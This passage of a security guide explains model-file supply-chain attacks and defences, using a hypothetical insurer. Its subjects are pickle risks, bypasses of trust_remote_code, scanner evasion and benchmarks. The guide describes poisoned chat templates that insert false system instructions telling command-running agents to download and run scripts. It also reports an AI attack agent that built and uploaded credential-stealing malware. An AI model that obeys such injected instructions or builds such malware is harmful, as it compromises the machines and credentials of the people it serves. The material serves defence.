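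For one small fraud classifier, the hypothetical insurer can ask the contractor to resave the weights in a format that can't call functions, so it doesn't need PickleBall.

### Other formats

Qin and colleagues distinguish data-based formats, which limit a file to a fixed layout of data, from code-based formats, which include instructions for rebuilding objects. The table below is based mainly on Kellas and colleagues (2025). For TorchScript, it also uses information from the security company Protect AI, which warns that a TorchScript file can carry malicious code because the format includes code with the model.

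| Format | What a file stores | Can loading run code by design? | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including PyTorch archives | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Yes | The design itself; two flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader, the later one fixed in 2.10.0 |
| SafeTensors | Weight values only | No | No dangerous operation known, and independent auditors have examined it |
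| GGUF | Model data laid out for fast loading, especially of LLMs | No | No dangerous operation known |
| ONNX | A model in a form that different libraries can exchange | Not normally | Some operations are open to abuse in specific settings; no real attacks seen |
| Keras models saved as H5 | Weights and the structure of the network | Yes, through callbacks or executable metadata | The design itself |
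| TorchScript | A PyTorch model together with its code | Yes | CVE-2025-32434, fixed in PyTorch 2.6.0 |

The entries for SafeTensors and GGUF describe what the formats allow. A program that reads either one could still have a bug that an attacker can exploit with a malformed file, as happened with PyTorch's restricted loader. TorchScript should become less common, since PyTorch listed it as deprecated in version 2.10.

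If the fraud classifier is a neural network, SafeTensors is the best choice in the table. However, Ohayon and colleagues note that a file with only weights doesn't describe the model's architecture, so the recipient needs separate code to build the model. If that code comes from the same repository, the recipient has to decide whether to trust it as well.

### How common pickle still is

Qin and colleagues surveyed 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were new between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3%. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

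This figure is much lower than the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025, but the two surveys measured different things. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, and many old ones still have pickle files. They also identified formats by file extension alone. When Qin and colleagues examined the suspected files that Hugging Face hadn't successfully scanned, they found that 580 did not need pickle. So the comparison can't show how quickly pickle is disappearing, though it suggests that popular new repositories use it less than old ones do.

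When unpopular repositories are included, however, Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 SafeTensors files.

Even an LLM with its weights in SafeTensors may come with a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that other people had trained further and published with a pickle file of training settings. If the insurer's LLM came from such a repository, the insurer could delete that file, because the server wouldn't need it to answer customers.

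## How other files in a model repository cause harm

If the hypothetical insurer deletes the leftover pickle file, its LLM's repository will still contain a configuration file, a chat template and perhaps Python code. SafeTensors protects none of these, because it is only a format for weights. The loader may import that Python code, or follow a value in the configuration file to code in another repository. The chat template may add text to every conversation, which can do harm even if no code runs.

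### What `trust_remote_code` promises

Hugging Face maintains two widely used libraries for loading models, Transformers (mainly for text) and Diffusers (for generating images, video and audio). Both include code for common kinds of model. A developer whose model works differently can put the missing code in the repository as a Python file and name that file in the configuration. The function `from_pretrained` then reads the configuration, fetches the Python file and imports it. As with a pickle file, the code runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it.

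The `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default, is meant to stop a loader from running a repository's custom code without the user's knowledge. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that when a loader finds custom code, it should stop with an error, give the file's address and prompt the user to inspect the file before turning the setting on.

With the setting off, no Python from the repository should run during loading, but turning it on lets that code run whether or not anyone has read it. The setting also has no effect on a script that the user starts by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release with a nearly identical description page. The page told users to run a Python script, which downloaded a program that steals passwords. Because users ran the script themselves,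 no loader could have blocked it.

### A configuration value that led to code

For about six months, an attacker could make Transformers load their own code by changing one value in `config.json`. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, was in how Transformers chose the code for attention, the calculation an LLM uses to relate each fragment of text to the others. An optional package called `kernels` lets Transformers download fast code for such calculations from the hub. Transformers stored its choice of code in an internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, but the loader also accepted a value for that field from the repository's configuration, so an attacker could set it to point to their own code.

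According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, the code then ran with all the victim's operating system permissions. It ran even when `trust_remote_code` was off, and the victim saw no warning.

Pluto Security found the fault and reports in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that it affects Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines with the `kernels` package. Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025. Upgrading to version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixes the fault. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security's range is probably the better guide to past exposure because it identifies the release that introduced the fault.

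SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports an estimated 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions. This is a poor measure of how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the count doesn't show who had also installed `kernels`. If the insurer's server had both, the testers should upgrade Transformers and then check which models the server loaded during those six months.

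OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a related fault in Transformers 5.2.0 that affected LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. Even if the user turned `trust_remote_code` off, a value in the repository's configuration could override that choice later in the loading process and allow the repository's code to run.

### A check at one moment and a load at another

The Diffusers flaws had a different cause. `from_pretrained` worked in two stages. First, a function named `download` read the configuration, looked for custom code and enforced `trust_remote_code`. Then the loader read the configuration again from the downloaded copy, worked out which Python file to use and imported it. This stage had no check of its own, so an attacker only needed the loader to find code that `download` had missed.

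Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran found two ways to do this. In one, when a user didn't ask for a custom pipeline (the code that coordinates a model's parts), the loader turned Python's empty value, `None`, into the file name `None.py` and imported that file if it existed. `download` didn't check for that file. The file could also return a working pipeline, so the user would get the expected images and have little reason to suspect anything.

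The other, CVE-2026-45804, relied on timing. `download` fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, and each request took the newest version of the repository. An attacker who changed the configuration between the requests could pass the check with a harmless version and then have the loader import code named in the changed version. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds on their own machines.

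An attacker couldn't reliably hit that gap for a chosen victim, but a popular repository offers many chances. If 10,000 users a day download a repository for the first time, at evenly spread moments, then on average 0.035 of them will be in the gap at any instant. An attacker who swaps the configuration and restores it 29 times can therefore expect about one victim. Users who already have all the files are safe from this attack because the loader doesn't make the second request.

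Another researcher, known on GitHub as Vancir, reported three more variants, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes them. In one, the user loads a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, and the check looks for custom code only in the first. In the other two, the user loads the model from a copy on disk, so the loader never calls `download` and never reaches the check.

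The variants that involve local copies matter most for a careful organisation. The insurer might copy every approved model to an internal server to avoid surprises from the hub, and thereby bypass the safeguard. Diffusers 0.38.0, released in spring 2026, fixes all of these flaws by moving the check to the function that loads custom code, so it runs whether the file comes from the hub or the disk.

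Zaban and Shani also reported a timing flaw in Transformers that affects users who turn on `trust_remote_code`. In some cases the library fetches the configuration from one version of a repository and the code from a newer one. A publisher with a good reputation could add malicious code and remove it soon after. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file, but runs the file anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw. Users can reduce the risk by pinning a revision, which means naming the exact version they want.

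Zaban and Shani describe no real attack that used any of these flaws, but the flaws show that a tester can't rely on the setting. A simple test is to put a harmless marked Python file in a private repository, load the repository with `trust_remote_code` off, and see whether the mark appears in the log. The tester should then repeat this from a local copy.

### Poisoned chat templates

The chat template is a short program that assembles the text the LLM receives. It is written in Jinja, a templating language. GGUF files contain the template alongside the weights. Repositories with SafeTensors or PyTorch weights usually keep it in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

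The template runs before every reply and can add anything to the text. At the invented insurer, an altered template might insert a line when a customer mentions a burst pipe, apparently from the insurer, saying that such refunds need no check against the records. The insurer's filter would miss the line because it examines the customer's message before the template runs. The customer wouldn't see the line either, as it would appear only in a log of the final text sent to the LLM.

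Pillar Security (2025) publicised this attack in July and found that the hub could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Testers therefore have to read the template in the downloaded file. Pillar Security had reported the problem in June to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running LLMs on a personal computer. Neither classed it as a vulnerability in its platform, which left users to vet the models. This position is partly defensible because templates are meant to add text, but most users have never opened a template.

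Templates can also threaten the server, depending on the software that runs them. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) explains that runtimes written in C++ use a restricted form of Jinja with no Python behind it, so a template can't reach the operating system through Python. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox. Some servers use ordinary Jinja without a sandbox, and a template may be able to run commands on them.

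### Five malicious models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. He found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, users had downloaded them 2,428 times.

The account Mir2k published two of the models. Each had a Windows remote-control program attached after the last tensor. Software that loads GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the header, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. (The SafeTensors loader rejects a file with extra data at the end.) The templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the LLM begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

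The account timdedid published three identical models that contained no hidden program. When a user's message included a common phrase, the models' template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download and run a script.

Loading any of the five models did not by itself infect anyone, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A user, or an agent with permission, had to run the command. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and copies from before 26 November had the hidden program but not the template that triggered it. Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads and that one person may download a model several times, although his title refers to "2400+ Victims". The number of confirmed infections is unknown and could be zero.

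Reports differ on when Hugging Face removed the models. Düzgün wrote on 27 November that they were still online. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five and that downloads had reached 2,807. 黃, in the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, gives the same total but dates the full removal to 29 November. The 28th is more likely, since Faisal had already reported the removal that day, and the time difference between Pakistan and Hong Kong might explain the discrepancy. Faisal also found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models.

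The scan found five malicious models among more than three million repositories, which is reassuringly few, but it looked only for particular tricks in GGUF files and templates on a single day. It could not have counted repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, including 13 that the company had disabled two days earlier.

### A credential stealer published by an AI agent

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts the security company JFrog's investigation of those 13 repositories. On 24 November a new account published what looked like a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight LLM. The `auto_map` field in `config.json` directed the loader to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on would have run a program that collected passwords and keys from their machine. The repository also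 contained two malicious pickle files and a template written to escape Jinja's sandbox.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent built for attacking computer systems, had made and uploaded the files. ARTEX used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine, and the program published the agent's API key and database password on Hugging Face.

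Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model that had no weights. It contained no pickle file for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The company disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else, so the case has no known victims.

The program sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that a company is unlikely to block if it uses it. The insurer could let its servers download from Hugging Face but stop them from uploading to it. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, says the defences that matter are "the unglamorous ones", such as controlling outgoing traffic.

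A tester shouldn't treat popularity as evidence that a repository is safe, because download counts can also be inflated. The fake OpenAI repository from May had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer's view that the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate.

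Datasets carry a similar risk. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began with dataset files that its processing system treated as code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### What to inspect in each file

A review applies only to the version the tester read. For example, approving a Mir2k template on 25 November would have been correct, but that approval would have been wrong a day later. The insurer's testers should therefore download the whole repository at one revision, record the revision's identifier, and have the server load that copy. They should also record the versions of Transformers and Diffusers, because a repository that is harmless with one version may run code with another.

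| File | What to inspect | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Description page and setup instructions | The publisher's exact name; any command for the reader to run | A near-copy of a well-known publisher's page; a script that users must start by hand |
| Python files and other scripts, including those in subfolders | Everything they import, read and contact | A file that the model doesn't need; `None.py`; code that reads passwords or opens a network connection |
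| `config.json` and `model_index.json` | `auto_map`, custom classes and references to other repositories | A value for `_attn_implementation_internal`; a setting that turns `trust_remote_code` on |
| `tokenizer_config.json` and `chat_template.jinja` | Every condition, and every sentence that the template can add | A test for particular words in the user's message; commands or web addresses |
| GGUF files | The template inside the downloaded file; the point where the last tensor ends | A template that differs from the one on the hub; data after the last tensor |
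| SafeTensors files | Whether the repository has all the weights that the configuration calls for | A "model" with no weights |
| Pickle files | Whether the application needs them | A leftover file that nobody can account for |
| Revision history | Changes since the last review | New code or a new template with no explanation |

Templates take the most judgement to check, because Pillar Security advises looking for unexpected if/else statements and ordinary templates are full of expected ones, for example to tell the user's messages from the LLM's replies. The testers can run a few conversations through both the repository's template and the original developer's, and compare the resulting texts. Any difference needs an explanation. It is better to compare the two templates line by line as well, since the test conversations may not include the phrase that triggers the attack, and identical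 results therefore don't prove that the template is safe.

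## Checking a model file before it is loaded

The insurer needs an intake procedure, a fixed series of checks that every model file goes through before it reaches a server. Reading the scripts and templates in a repository doesn't show whether the model file is safe to load. In the order below, the team loads the file only after learning what it can without loading it.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
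|---|---|---|
| 1. Pin the exact version and record every file's hash | Changes that anyone makes after the review | A file that was malicious from the start |
| 2. Verify the publisher and the signature | A copy under a similar name; a file that someone altered on the way | A malicious publisher, or an honest one whose key or account someone has stolen |
| 3. Prefer a format that holds only data | Code that runs by design during loading | Bugs in the program that reads the format; backdoors in the weights |
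| 4. Scan the file | Functions that the scanner's makers know to be dangerous | Functions they haven't thought of; files the scanner can't read |
| 5. Use a restricted loader | Calls to any function outside its list | Flaws in the loader; misuse of permitted functions |
| 6. Load first on an isolated machine with no credentials or network | Code that acts during loading | Code that waits for a date, an input or a different machine |
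| 7. Convert the model and store an internal copy | Code left in the original file; later changes on the hub | Backdoors in the weights, which survive conversion |

The first attempt to load a file with the restricted loader should also happen on the isolated machine, because PyTorch's restricted loader has had two serious flaws. A SafeTensors file needs neither a restricted loader nor conversion, which is a good reason to ask suppliers for that format.

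### What a signature proves

A hash is useful only if the insurer has a trustworthy one to compare it with. Someone who can replace a file on a web page can probably replace the hash shown beside it. A publisher can also sign the file with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signing program lists the model's files with their hashes and then signs the list. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the configuration and the chat template, and changing any of them makes verification fail. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, which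 spares them from managing keys. A bare key shows only that its holder signed the model, so the insurer has to identify the holder some other way.

NVIDIA signs every model version it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF and Google have built a prototype that automatically signs a model when its author uploads it to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. But someone who stole the author's password could presumably upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it.

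A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is harmless, that its training data were clean or that the publisher tested it. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which software with a backdoor went unnoticed for months, partly because it had a valid certificate. He concludes that organisations must also scan signed models. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, but his argument is still sound. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the insurer has to check the version as well as the signer.

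### How scanners decide

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions they find with a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions and passes anything that isn't on it. It therefore raises few alarms about ordinary models, but it misses any dangerous function its makers didn't list. ModelScan also reads some formats other than pickle, including H5.

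Fickling flags any function that is not on its list of permitted functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes changes that adapted the tool to AI models, but Qin and colleagues report that Fickling's default list permits only a few of Python's built-in items, such as `set` and `bool`. Most models need functions from a machine-learning library, so Fickling flags them.

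PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches. It labels functions on the forbidden list dangerous and functions on neither list suspicious. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, object that this leaves users to judge the unknown functions, which they often lack the expertise to do. Users often face this judgement: of the 8,859 pickle models with a valid scan result in Qin and colleagues' survey, Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 (34%) "caution".

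*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes a tool that later researchers named ModelTracer. The tool loads the model in a Docker container, a partly isolated environment, and records the Python functions that run and the system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or make a network connection. A command that runs will leave a trace no matter how the attacker disguised the file.

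It is difficult to tell the model's actions from those of the libraries around it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a harmless model that ModelTracer flagged because a package loaded with it opened a network socket. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it runs a potentially malicious file, which is unsafe on a user's own machine. This is a good reason not to run ModelTracer on a laptop, but a weaker one if the insurer has a spare machine that it wipes afterwards.

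*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool intended to avoid false alarms. It links each system call to the loading or prediction step that caused it, even when the model starts other programs, and compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. It also runs the model on made-up input, because some code acts only when the model makes a prediction. The median analysis takes 12.3 seconds. ModelShield still misses code that does nothing during the analysis. Kellas and colleagues' tests included one such file, with a payload that would not run by itself but that another malicious pickle could trigger.

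DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, simulates loading a model file. It lets the usual library, such as PyTorch, open the file and find the pickle instructions, then takes over before any of them run. It executes the routine instructions, but for those that import, call or alter something, it only records what would have happened and which earlier steps led there. It then discards everything irrelevant to security. In one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded states to two, which showed that the function `eval` would have run a string of the attacker's code. An LLM then checks whether what remains is consistent with rebuilding a model.

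DITTO can therefore accept `getattr` in one file and flag it in another, which a scanner that checks only names cannot do. But the attacker writes some of the text the LLM reads, so prompt injection might work against DITTO itself. An engineer should read the shortened record as well as the verdict, especially since two states take only a few minutes to read.

### Why scanners miss files

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub had not marked as unsafe. It named the technique nullifAI and published its findings in February. Either model would have connected the victim's machine to an outsider who could then give it commands.

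PickleScan probably missed the malicious files because their maker had compressed them in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. The pickle instructions inside were also broken at a point shortly after the malicious part. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code ran before the load failed. PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so for a broken file it reported an error but didn't flag the file as dangerous.

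ReversingLabs confirmed this by making harmless files that only wrote text to a new file. PickleScan warned about the intact version but only gave an error for the damaged one, even though loading either version created the text file. Hugging Face removed the malicious models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. The models probably posed little threat to ordinary users, because PyTorch's normal loading function can't open a 7z file. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes ReversingLabs' Karlo Zanki, who thought the models looked like a trial of a new method.

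JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more flaws in PickleScan. JFrog reported them on 29 June 2025, and the maintainers fixed them 65 days later in version 0.0.31.

| Flaw | What PickleScan did | What PyTorch did with the same file |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | Chose how to read the file from its extension, and failed if the extension was wrong | Looked at the contents and loaded it |
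| CVE-2025-10156 | Stopped when a checksum in the ZIP archive was wrong | Ignored the checksum and loaded it |
| CVE-2025-10157 | Compared only full module names with its forbidden list, so parts of a forbidden module counted as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" | Called the function |

JFrog gives all three a severity of 9.3 out of 10. For CVE-2025-10157, the real severity depends on how the user handles suspicious files, since PickleScan did report the file. An organisation that blocks suspicious files until somebody reviews them would have stopped the file.

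These faults have three general causes: an incomplete list, a scanner that reads a file differently from the loader, and a scan that stops on an error. Liu and colleagues searched for all three. They found 133 functions that attackers could misuse, most of which the scanners did not recognize. They also found 22 routes by which five common libraries reach pickle data, and 19 of these routes were missed by every scanner they tested. Finally, they found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error.

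Longer blocklists help, but probably no list will ever be complete. GitLab's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist* (2026) records that in March 2026 PickleScan 1.0.3 still failed to block at least seven Python standard library modules that can run commands or code, and gave a clean result for files that used them.

A second scanner doesn't always help. GitLab's *Picklescan has pickle parsing logic flaw* (2025) describes a single flaw that let malicious files past PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's own scanning. The insurer would gain more from pairing PickleScan with a tool that uses a different detection method, such as Fickling or DITTO, than from adding another scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions.

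Failed scans are easier to deal with. picklescan's documentation, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three exit codes (numbers a program returns when it ends): 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A script that blocks files only on code 1 will let through every file whose scan failed. JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This will sometimes block a harmless file with a damaged archive, but downloading it again takes little effort.

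A file that nobody scanned also produces no warning. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle models on Hugging Face without a valid scan result. Users can also tell PickleScan to skip files and folders, and a forgotten exclusion might leave a whole directory unscanned. The insurer should therefore compare the number of files scanned with the number it expected.

### The first load

The isolated machine should hold no passwords, cloud keys or customer data, and the team should wipe it after each model. Without a network, a malicious program can't send anything out, but the log will show that it tried. Since harmless libraries also open sockets, the testers should first load a model they trust from the same library and compare the two logs.

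Isolation is worthwhile even for formats designed to be safer than pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports flaws in Keras and Skops (a format for scikit-learn models) that let a file open a command line on the machine that loaded it.

Conversion has to wait until this stage, because converting a pickled model normally means loading it. If code in the original file took over the machine, it could also have tampered with the conversion. A data-only format limits the damage, but the weights could still be wrong. The testers should run the same inputs through the original and converted models and compare the outputs.

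### The insurer's fraud classifier

Suppose the contractor says the invented insurer's classifier is a set of decision trees built with scikit-learn. According to Ali and Case, scikit-learn models come in pickle format or joblib, an extension of pickle.

The testers compute the hash of the file on the server and phone the contractor for the hash of the copy it delivered. The two match, so nobody has replaced the file in storage. The contractor has never signed a model, but it agrees to sign the next version and hands over its public key at a meeting, because a key that arrived in the same email as the model would prove very little.

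SafeTensors is a poor fit for decision trees, so the testers choose ONNX for the converted model. Casey and colleagues list ONNX as unsafe because an attacker can put commands in a model's metadata. However, their attack also requires the victim to extract and run those commands, usually with a script the attacker supplies, and the insurer's server does neither.

PickleScan finds nothing dangerous but marks several scikit-learn functions as suspicious, and Fickling flags the file, as it would almost any scikit-learn model. An engineer spends an hour checking the 11 functions and classes that the file imports and finds that scikit-learn needs all of them to rebuild the trees. Because the server uses `pickle.load`, she writes a small restricted loader, following the recipe in Python's documentation, that allows only those 11.

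On the isolated machine, the model loads without starting a program or attempting a connection. The testers convert the pickle file to ONNX and score 5,000 invented claims with both versions. The scores agree except for rounding. The ONNX file now goes on the server, and the pickle file goes into an offline archive. These checks would not reveal whether the contractor had trained the classifier to give one repair firm's claims a low score.

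McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends scanning a model again before deployment in case someone altered it in storage. For an approved file, comparing hashes detects such changes more reliably. A new scan is still useful because the scanner's list may have grown since the last one. The insurer could rescan its archive after every update.

### Bills of materials

The insurer also needs to know where each approved model is running, so it can act when someone reports a problem with one. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a system's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of an SBOM for AI, in seven groups that cover the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries for a model include its name, version, producer, licence and hash, and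 the earlier models it derives from.

The guidance is voluntary and adds to the general requirements for software. Two months later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad changed those general requirements with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the new list replaces one from 2021.

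The G7 text allows the model's hash to cover the weights, the model file or other related files. This is too loose for the insurer, because a hash of the weights alone stays the same when an attacker changes the chat template. The insurer should record a hash for every file, as the OpenSSF standard does. A bill of materials will also be incomplete if people don't report the models they download. The data scientist who downloaded the forgotten classifier in spring told nobody about it, and wouldn't have filled in a form. A weekly search of the servers for model files would have found the classifier.

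### Testing the pipeline with a harmless marker

A red team can now use the harmless marked file to test whether the procedure works. If the file's dated line appears in the log, the file ran, and the log shows where and when. One person in the security team should know about the test in advance so that an alarm doesn't lead to a real emergency response.

The insurer's rules of engagement already keep such files off public hubs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports uploading malicious test models to Hugging Face, but only after the company gave explicit permission.

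The invented insurer's testers try four cases:

| Test | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A marked file that uses a function on PickleScan's forbidden list | The pipeline blocks it and alerts someone | Blocked, but the alert went to an engineer who had left in March |
| An ordinary harmless model, cut short so that the scan fails | The pipeline blocks it as unscanned | Approved, because the script looked only for exit code 1 |
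| An approved model with one description field changed | The hash check rejects it | Rejected |
| A marked file copied straight into the staging server's model folder | The server refuses a file with no approval | The server loaded it, and the line appeared in the log |

The truncated model contains nothing malicious, but it exposes the same weakness that made the broken nullifAI files hard to catch. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-152*, the public record of PickleScan's checksum flaw, also describes a scan that halts, leaving users to wrongly consider the file safe. Testers can use the truncated model to check any pipeline for this weakness without knowing how to evade a scanner.

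The marked file is less suitable for testing scanners that judge behaviour, such as ModelShield, which reports a model only if it does something harmful. Writing a line to a log isn't harmful, so a clean result would be correct. Testers of such a scanner should agree on a special rule that recognises the marker. They can then check everything that follows a detection, including who gets the alert and how long they take to respond.

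The insurer fixes the script so that a file proceeds only on exit code 0, sends alerts to a shared rota instead of one person, and makes the server compare each file's hash with the approved list before loading it. The testers then repeat all four cases, including the one that passed, because changing the script could have broken the hash check.

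## Measuring how well model-file scanners work

The hypothetical insurer's four tests showed what its pipeline does with a scan result, but four files are too few to measure how often the scanner is right. That requires scanning hundreds of files already known to be safe or malicious and counting the correct verdicts. Researchers published several such tests in 2025 and 2026. Their results differ widely, in one case for the same version of the same scanner, and much of the difference comes from which files they chose and how they counted.

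### Precision, recall, false-positive rate and decision rate

| Measure | Calculation | How a useless scanner could score perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Malicious files flagged ÷ all files flagged | Flag one obvious file and pass the rest |
| Recall | Malicious files flagged ÷ malicious files judged | Flag everything |
| False-positive rate | Harmless files flagged ÷ harmless files judged | Flag nothing |
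| Decision rate | Files that receive either verdict ÷ all labelled files | Answer at random |

The decision rate is the easiest to forget, because the other three measures usually leave out files without a verdict. A scanner that crashes on 99 of 100 malicious files and flags the last one would then have a recall of 100%.

Many researchers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. F1 doesn't count harmless files that the scanner correctly passes, and it usually leaves out files the scanner didn't classify. It also depends on the mix of files, since precision falls when malicious files become rarer, even if the scanner hasn't changed.

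### Perfect accuracy on half the files

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) designed a test to separate accuracy from the decision rate. They made 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of a file would count only once. Of these families, 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten were deliberately damaged and had no label. The team ran ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, an open-source scanner from Promptfoo. The precision and F1 figures for ModelAudit and Fickling below follow from the published counts.

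| | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families flagged, of 70 | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Malicious families without a verdict | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless families flagged, of 65 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless families without a verdict | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Decision rate | 49.6% | 100% | 81.5% |
| Precision | 100% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| Recall, among families judged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
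| F1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

ModelScan judged only 67 of the 135 labelled families, but made no errors on those. A pipeline that approves any file whose scan fails would have let 48 malicious families through.

ModelAudit caught everything malicious, but its F1 of 0.70 is only slightly above the 0.68 that a program would score on the same families by flagging every file. Fickling flagged every labelled family it judged, so its verdicts in this test did not help distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

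The benefit of using several scanners depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts. Lan and colleagues found that if any scanner's alarm is enough to reject a file, adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit makes no difference. The three together catch all 70 malicious families and flag 60 harmless ones, as ModelAudit does alone. The insurer could instead accept ModelScan's verdict where it gives one and use ModelAudit for the rest. According to the published counts, this would still catch all 70 and would reduce the false alarms from 60 to 20. However, it relies on ModelScan's clean verdicts being correct, and other tests found malicious files that ModelScan had passed.

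Speed might also affect the choice of scanner. The median scan took 0.06 seconds with Fickling, about one second with ModelAudit and 14.3 seconds with ModelScan. Lan and colleagues didn't keep details of the computer's processor or memory, so the times are useful only for comparing the three scanners.

### Two scanners tested by their developers

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models that they call PickleBench. The ShadowPickle team, discussed below, uses the same name for a different collection. The false-positive and miss rates in this table cover only the models that each scanner managed to judge. DITTO's figures are averages over three runs.

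| Scanner | Models judged, of 1,051 | False-positive rate | Malicious models missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |

ModelScan has the highest F1 of the three older scanners, but that score excludes the 218 models the scanner couldn't classify. The published rates imply that ModelScan caught 76 of the 92 malicious models, or 83%.

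DITTO's lead is large, but its developers also assembled the test. They made nine of the 92 malicious files to exploit weaknesses they had designed DITTO to overcome. Leaving those nine out wouldn't affect the false-positive rates, where DITTO has its clearest advantage. A test by another team, on models DITTO's developers had never seen, would still be better evidence.

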